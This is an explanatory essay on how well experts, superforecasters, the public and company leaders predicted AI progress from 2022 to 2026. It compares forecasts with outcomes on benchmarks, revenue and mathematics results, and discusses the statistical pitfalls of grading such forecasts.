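By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were in. They ranged from AI to carbon capture, so the raw errors came in dollars, tonnes and percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute expressed differences in accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary from one person to another. The general form of such a standardised score is

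z = (score − reference score) / standard deviation of scores

The comparison here is with the median participant. If participants' accuracy scores follow a bell curve, someone half a standard deviation above the median is more accurate than about 69% of the others, and someone one standard deviation above is more accurate than about 84%.

The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant, and superforecasters had nearly the same accuracy as experts answering questions in their own field. But with 38 questions on such different subjects, a real difference of moderate size could easily go undetected.

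Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend.

FRI attributes the formulas' success to the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, the "no change" formula's forecast of 0% gets a perfect score, while a forecast of 5% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0025. Suppose there are ten independent questions about such events, and 5% is the right probability for each. There is a 60% chance that none of the events occurs, and then the formula beats a forecaster who gave the right probabilities. If even one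 event occurs, the formula gets the worst possible Brier score on that question and an infinite logarithmic penalty. Losing to "no change" over three years is therefore not as bad as it sounds, especially in a tournament about catastrophes. Losing to the trend line is harder to excuse, because a forecaster could have drawn the line first and departed from it only for good reason.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times as large as the gap between the best and worst groups. The median may have beaten the "no change" formula (FRI describes the evidence as weak but positive), but it did not beat the trend. For someone commissioning a forecast, these results suggest that having many forecasters matters more than whether they are superforecasters or specialists.

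Taking the median helps when people err in different directions. Suppose the right answer is 80 and three people say 60, 70 and 95. Their average error is 15, but their median of 70 is off by only 10. If they say 50, 60 and 70 instead, their average error is 20, and their median of 60 is also off by 20. When nearly everyone's forecast is too low, the combined forecast is too low however one calculates it. That is roughly what happened to the Hypermind crowd, and to the XPT's participants when they forecast AI.

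### Four surprises about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three were about scores on the tests MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY, the last of which measures understanding of long passages of text. The fourth was about the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

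| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A test score is a quantity, so the figures in the first three rows are presumably the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. An unbiased forecaster's figures would average about 50% on this measure. If this reading is right, the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was close to perfect, but their average of 24.6% still means they expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters' 9.7% means they were much more surprised.

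How bad the Olympiad forecast looks depends on the scoring rule. Treated as a yes-or-no event that happened, it gives these penalties:

| | Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |

Both groups scored terribly under the Brier rule, and the superforecasters' penalty was only 14% larger than the experts'. Under the logarithmic rule, which separates small probabilities more sharply, it was 54% larger. Both groups wrongly thought AI was unlikely to be able to do hard mathematics by 2025, but the difference between the superforecasters' 2% and the experts' 9% could have mattered to someone deciding whether to prepare for it.

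By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

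In all six cases, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, so a few unusually optimistic individuals don't explain the pattern. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and superforecasters may tend to expect most things to change little. If so, which group does better depends heavily on whether the technologies in the questions advance quickly.

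### How badly the superforecasters did on AI

The strongest evidence against the superforecasters is that the relevant news was available during the tournament, since checking the news and updating is supposed to be what they do best. Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH came out at the end of June 2022, and the median date of the first forecasts was in July. Yet the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, which meant they were 95% sure that two more years would add less than five points to a score that had just risen by more than 40. Steinhardt thinks they missed Minerva, possibly because they ran out of time.

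They raised their forecasts by the final stage, around October. One participant cited the first Hypermind results in the tournament's discussions and took them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". But the group's final forecasts still gave the actual MATH score a probability of only 9.3%. Better forecasts were possible with the information available at the time. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80% and Steinhardt's was 80.7%, and the Metaculus crowd had done well on both tests for 2023.

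Based on his comparison, Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The comparison also changed his opinion of experts. He had thought, from hallway conversations, that they underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suspects that experts think harder when they have to write down a number and can win some money, and that those who volunteer to make forecasts are more likely to be right. The XPT's experts had also volunteered, so AI researchers in general may not forecast as well as they did. These experts, too, were badly wrong about the Olympiad.

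One reason to judge the superforecasters less harshly is that the four outcomes were closely related, since all of them depended on how quickly language models improved, especially at mathematics. If the outcomes were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If they were perfectly correlated, the ratio would be only between two and four, the range for the individual questions. That is too small to show that one group understands AI better, particularly since anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have seemed accurate over these three years.

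The results also depend on which tests were chosen. Hypermind's forecasters overestimated progress on altered pictures in the same year that they underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about laundry. If the XPT's four questions had been about robots and image recognition, the superforecasters' cautious forecasts might have been accurate. The average of 9.7% also leaves out the other indicators of AI progress among the 38 questions.

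It is fair to conclude that in 2022 the superforecasters underestimated how much language models were about to improve, and that the AI experts did too, but by less. There is much weaker evidence that superforecasters are worse than experts at forecasting AI in general. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including the one about Nick Bostrom and AGI, to which the experts gave 9% and the superforecasters 1%.

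## How forecasts made from 2023 to 2026 are coming out

By the spring of 2023, forecasters had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they had more reason than the XPT's participants to expect a lot from language models. Most of the forecasts made since then about test scores, revenue and mathematics have still turned out too low. Forecasters overestimated a few things, such as how much Americans would worry about AI, and several company leaders have missed dates they set themselves.

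The largest batch of results for a single year comes from an AI Digest survey that asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. FRI has published some early comparisons for LEAP, and Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) adds others. Todd is a LEAP panellist, so he is partly assessing his own forecasts. For dates that have not yet arrived, the last column gives the latest figure.

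| Subject of the forecast | Who made it, and when | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, about a year ahead | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score, 2030 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33%, on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025 |
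| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public, April–May 2026 | 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Share of US working hours that AI assists, end of 2025 | LEAP panel, 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, about a year ahead | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters, date not given | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
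| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, about a year ahead | 2% | About 0.6% |
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem | ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | LEAP superforecasters, experts and public, published February 2026 | 2028, 2030 and 2033 | Probably level in July 2026 |
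| AI is more intelligent than any single human | Elon Musk, late 2024 | By the end of 2025 | Missed |

### Test scores

On FrontierMath's mathematics problems, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI to score 75% in 2030. Todd puts the actual score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' figure more than three years early. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI passed 32% about four months after he joined the panel, but his 2030 forecast may well prove accurate. Because no score can exceed 100%, the experts' 2030 forecast can be at most 25 points too low, which makes their error look much smaller in points than in years.

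LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests AI on difficult programming tasks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December 2025, but before FRI published the forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The test's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but FRI says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless.

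Todd gives a higher result, 53% by the end of 2025, without naming the problem set. A reader's comment under FRI's article may help explain the gap: the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. GPT-5.2 solved five, a score of 53% would mean eight, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two. The reader added that four earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, which makes the jump to five smaller than the percentages suggest. Either result is more than double the experts' forecast. Some panellists had expected high scores, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

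METR's time horizon measures how long a software task can be, in the time a human expert would need, before an AI model's success rate falls below a chosen level. LEAP asked the public, experts and superforecasters to forecast the best time horizon at the 80% level by the end of 2026. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the groups' median forecasts ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and was less than half an hour short of the other two, with more than seven months to go. The Forecasting Research Institute gives three hours only as the public's median, although Todd writes that "most" expected three hours and that AI got there in April.

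The same survey asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. Experts gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts' date is later than their own forecast for 2026 implied. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' date is much closer to what their own forecast for 2026 implied.

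### People who expected fast progress

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They were far more worried than AI researchers in general and expected much faster progress, so their results show how well people with this outlook forecast a single year.

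| Test | What it measures | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer, such as editing slides | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
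| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record, with two forecasts almost exactly right, one too high and two too low. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, and it raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench. But the organisers didn't update the reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened, and some forecasters reasoned from the old ones. The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain because it covers only five of the test's seven tasks.

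Epoch AI traces the Cybench miss partly to people who expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The respondents did less well on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for models acting autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The respondents' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge their skill. Their biggest miss was about biological help for non-experts, which the specialists in FRI's biosecurity study had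 also expected to come later. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A group's median forecast can also be good when many of its members are overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer to each question. One question was about how AI would rank against human entrants in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer falls inside more than half of them, even though respondents could have guaranteed being right by entering 0 to 100. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, before any had resolved.

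### Revenue, work and the wider economy

Revenue is the clearest case of even enthusiasts expecting too little. AI Digest's respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024; the figure for the end of 2024 would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from the end of 2024. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for only a small part of the error.

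The pattern continued in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. His own median forecast for all the leading companies was $225 billion. He thinks this may prove too high, which would make it his only overestimate.

LEAP's panel also underestimated the use of AI at work. Todd says most expected AI to assist with 4% of "work tasks" at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, though LEAP measures the share of working hours. Murphy and colleagues describe the experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 as roughly four times the level at the time, which puts that level between 4% and 5%. A forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 therefore allowed for no growth over the next few months. The miss is small in percentage points, and Todd notes that the result was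 within the range he had given.

Public concern grew much less than AI Digest's respondents expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only 0.625% did, up from about 0.4%. Some respondents had expected a surge of alarm over jobs and safety. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number, so the error may not reflect mistaken views about public opinion.

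Forecasts of modest economic change look right so far. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and that none has appeared. This is weak support for any particular view of AI, because people who expected nothing from the technology would have made the same forecast as people who expected great upheaval in the 2030s. The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth covers the whole period to 2029.

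Several more specific questions remain open. LEAP's median expert expected people with at most a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies from 2026 through 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Superforecasters expected 10% in 2040. Some panellists attributed the low figure to AI and others to the state of the economy, so a correct forecast won't show who was right about the cause. LEAP's question about driverless cars concerns 2027, so nobody can grade it yet either.

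### A mathematics problem expected around 2054

Measured in years, the largest miss came from the AI researchers surveyed in ESPAI. In December 2024 they were asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published what it called a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

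The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's unreleased system concluded that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, and that another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At that point nobody outside the company had verified the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the result in its headline but noted that it was controversial.

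Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a 6 October study by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result, but mathematicians who read the paper are not reading the argument that the computer checked.

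The case no longer depends on OpenAI's proof alone. On 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. Independent mathematicians checked it with several proof-checking programs the next day and found every step valid. Because Alpöge worked with Claude, whether "AI solved it" depends on how much human help the forecasting question allows.

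A median of 2054 doesn't rule out an earlier date, but it makes one within two years unlikely. Stretching the curve that fitted a typical HLMI answer so that it reaches 50% in 2054 gives only about a 1% chance of success by September 2026. The real average forecast probably gave a somewhat higher chance, because a minority of respondents usually name very early dates, but it would still have been badly wrong.

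LEAP's panel answered nearly the same question, about the Millennium Prize Problems, and may score better than you would expect from the news. Todd gave a 7% chance for the end of 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". But the Clay Institute requires a two-year wait, so on Dan Mayland's reading of the rules, nothing that appeared after 2025 could count for 2027. If Mayland is right, the question will resolve as "no" and Todd's forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.005, even though it was as poor a forecast of the mathematics as he says. The 2030 question is the first that the recent proofs could affect.

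### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders tend to make their predictions in interviews, without giving a probability or a rule for judging whether they were right. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That prediction has until the end of 2027 to come true. Musk had said a few months earlier that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

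AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had judged five well-known predictions by early September 2026 and counted four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders: Musk's, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one counted as correct was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be exaggerated, so one out of five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. Altman's prediction is also hard to grade, since companies did use agents in 2025 and he hadn't said how many would count.

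Many other predictions that fall due in 2026 are also too vague to check easily. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that the "RSI loop on algorithms" would probably close by December 2026, meaning that AI would by then be improving its own methods. Two people could watch the same laboratory all year and disagree about whether this had happened. An outsider can, however, check Peter Wildeford's prediction in the same collection that a data centre using a gigawatt of power would be fully operational before mid-2026.

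The most detailed early forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its authors are independent forecasters, not company leaders. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so changes it expected within a year were taking about 18 months. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic, by Todd's figures, was earning around $65 billion.

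### Todd's ranking of the groups

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18.

The ranking's placement of superforecasters fits the XPT, where they gave the actual AI results less than half the probability that the experts did, but it fits the newer LEAP figures much less well. Superforecasters had the highest median forecast of the three groups for METR's time horizon in 2026, and they expected it to reach eight hours two years earlier than the experts did. They also gave the earliest date for AI to match superforecasters. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their view of AI's importance about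 twice as much as the experts did, so the ranking may describe people who have since changed their minds.

Todd's view of company leaders is harder to check. A rule that lets a prediction take three times as long as promised is generous, and it can't yet be applied to the boldest claims, since Musk's date has passed but Amodei's has not. Todd does give one striking example. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". But a fair comparison would need a full list of company leaders' predictions, including the forgotten ones.

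Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also treated test scores as if they rose in equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. Three of his formal forecasts were within his ranges, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred.

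### When forecasters predicted their own rivals

Respondents to LEAP's fifth wave predicted when AI systems would beat superforecasters at forecasting, as measured by ForecastBench. This FRI test scores AI systems on questions about the future and compares them with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its February 2026 summary, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this question.

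Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the summary had left out the full report's caveats. Many of the superforecasters who gave an early date had also explained why an AI victory on this test wouldn't mean much. They said many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where fast access to records matters more than judgment. The human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust everyone's Brier scores for difficulty to compare them. New systems also enter every two weeks, and one may eventually win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one such win would be 64%.

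Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to defend them, but its criticism is mostly fair. FRI was right that superforecasters gave the earliest date, but "bullish" suggests they also expected AI to become the better forecaster in general, which many of them denied. Not all of them thought the test was too easy, though. One argued that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

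Good Judgment said superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI on questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The superforecasters' score of 0.40 was about a third lower than the AI's 0.59, and lower scores are better. That lead disappeared within five months.

### FRI's finding of likely parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. For the first time, an AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. AI had matched superforecasters in May on the other half of the test, questions generated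 automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

FRI tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time. That is no reason to think they differ, but it doesn't prove they are equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real gap. FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also admits that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable as time passes, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

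Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss their forecasts and update them. It also disputed how much judgment the market questions require. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely work out from climate data.

Good Judgment's strongest point is that the new leaders may be copying market prices. FRI had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system can score well by repeating a good market's price without adding any information, and FRI didn't say in its announcement whether the new leaders do this. Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test in which superforecasters gave a 100% chance of an American interest-rate cut in September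 2025, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90%. The cut happened, but a single correct forecast is very little evidence.

LEAP's question was about AI beating superforecasters, so matching them doesn't settle it. If an AI takes a clear lead soon, all three groups will have predicted too late a date, with the superforecasters off by the least.

### Contests against living opponents

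Metaculus asks people and AI systems the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that by mid-2027 AI would outperform its professional forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the platform. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a contest held from January to April 2026, with questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

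Ten professionals answered 99 questions, with three days for each, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems, or bots, answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' work. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, which kept luck on the shared ones from deciding who made the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking medians. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is

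score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a higher probability. These are the averages for each contest:

| Contest | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

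At a score of −20, if the professionals gave the right answer 80%, the bots would typically have given it about 65%, compared with 79% at a score of −1.25. The professionals' spring lead was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been clearly better or the bots slightly better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result, with a p-value of 0.935. In July, Good Judgment had said that Metaculus's professionals won every contest "by a large margin". That was a reasonable description of most contests up to mid-2025, but the results Metaculus has published since then do not support it.

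The best individual people kept a larger lead over the bots than the team scores suggest. In a combined ranking of individuals, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six, including the first four, in summer. Adding more bots to the AI team didn't help. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, probably because the weaker ones made the combined forecast worse.

AI systems have also done well in Metaculus's seasonal cup in 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He is not neutral, because he works with Preseen, a forecasting company whose AI came third in the spring cup, but he compares such results to exhibition matches and warns against concluding that AI and human forecasters are equal. He thinks AI systems do well because people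 often use judgment when proper analysis would take too long, while an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called the spring cup a statistical tie, since luck matters a lot with only about fifty questions. By November, the same blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI equals or beats top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. It was less confident about conditional forecasts. FRI had tested AI systems on these about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the blog thought the systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters, and FRI was preparing a new test.

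## What a partial record can show about long-range forecasts

Many of the best-known misses in AI forecasting are events that came sooner than forecasters expected, such as the Olympiad gold medal and the Millennium Prize proofs. Part of this pattern would appear even if every forecast had been perfectly calibrated, because the record in 2026 includes events that came early but not those that will happen in 2045. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that forecasters always expect AI progress too late, or that their dates for the rest of the century should be moved earlier to match.

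### Questions that settle early

Imagine a perfectly calibrated panel that gives dates for 100 unrelated events, each with a median of 10 years. Each event has a constant hazard, meaning that as long as it hasn't happened, it is equally likely to happen in any coming year. The chance that it has happened within t years is then

1 − 2^(−t/10)

which comes to about 19% at three years. So after three years about 19 of the events have happened, all of them before their median dates, and on average about eight and a half years before. Someone who checks only those 19 will report that the panel was much too slow every single time.

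| Years since the forecast | Events that have happened | Share of these that came before the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 100% |
| 20 | 75 | 67% |
| 30 | 88 | 57% |

The error shrinks slowly. The share in the last column would be 50% for a calibrated panel, but it is still 67% after 20 years.

Scoring every question at a date chosen in advance removes the error of counting only events that have happened. The panel's forecasts imply a 19% chance of each event by year three, which matches the 19 events out of 100 that happened by then. A panel that really was too slow, with medians of 20 years, would have given each event about a 10% chance and seen nearly twice as many events as it expected. That gap would be hard to put down to luck with 100 unrelated questions, but with ten it could easily be luck, because it would mean seeing two events instead of one.

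AI Digest's survey largely avoids the problem because it asked about the end of 2025, and its questions about test scores counted whatever the result. The Hypermind contest also fixed its dates in advance. ESPAI, by contrast, forecast a major mathematical proof by AI for about 2054, and critics can call that a miss only because AI got there early. To learn whether ESPAI's respondents generally predict milestones too late, one would have to work out what their forecasts implied for 2026 on every milestone, including those AI hasn't reached.

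Counting only predictions whose deadlines have passed causes the opposite error, making forecasters seem to predict events too early. Suppose an event will take ten years, and ten people guess 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 years. After three years, only the two-year guess has expired, and it was too early. This bias may partly explain why company leaders do so badly in collections of famous AI predictions.

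Both errors matter most when many questions are still open. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The test's finding that AI has probably caught up with superforecasters therefore applies mainly to short-range forecasts.

### Ten misses that may be one

When language models improve faster than expected, their scores in mathematics, programming and reading all rise together. A forecaster who was wrong about ten such tests may have made one mistake ten times. Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell us as much about a forecaster's average error as

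effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions would.

| Correlation between errors | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of independent tests can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between tests. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of tests gives no more information than two independent ones would. The correlation for AI tests is hard to know, but 0.5 is plausible for tests that measure similar skills and on which the same few models hold the records.

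Correlation also changes how surprising a run of misses is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of ten very high scores, and all ten happen. If the ten were independent, the chance of this would be one in ten billion, and the forecaster would clearly be incompetent. If all ten depended on a single breakthrough, the chance would be 10%, and even a good forecaster should expect a run of misses like this occasionally.

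According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts think forecasters had one large piece of bad luck over the whole period from 2022 to 2026 and should do better from now on. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

The order of the misses can help us test for bias. After a surprise, forecasters can start their next forecast from the new level, so a good forecaster's error this year should be unrelated to last year's. Misses in the same direction year after year are therefore much stronger evidence of bias than many misses in one year. If each year's result has an even chance of landing above the median forecast, four in a row will land above it only one time in 16.

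The forecasts have not all missed in the same direction. Hypermind's forecasters were far too low on MMLU in 2022, and again in 2023 even after seeing the first result. But the Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated progress in 2023, and AI Digest's respondents had mixed results forecasting test scores for 2025. Revenue forecasts were too low for both 2025 and 2026. So bad luck is a fairly plausible explanation for the errors on test scores and a less plausible one for revenue, though different people made these forecasts, which cover only a few years.

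Asking the same short list of questions every year is more useful than asking a long list once. Organisers should also ask about subjects that don't depend on language models. The XPT asked about hydrogen and carbon capture, and those results contradicted the impression that forecasters always underestimate progress.

### Tests that change after the forecast

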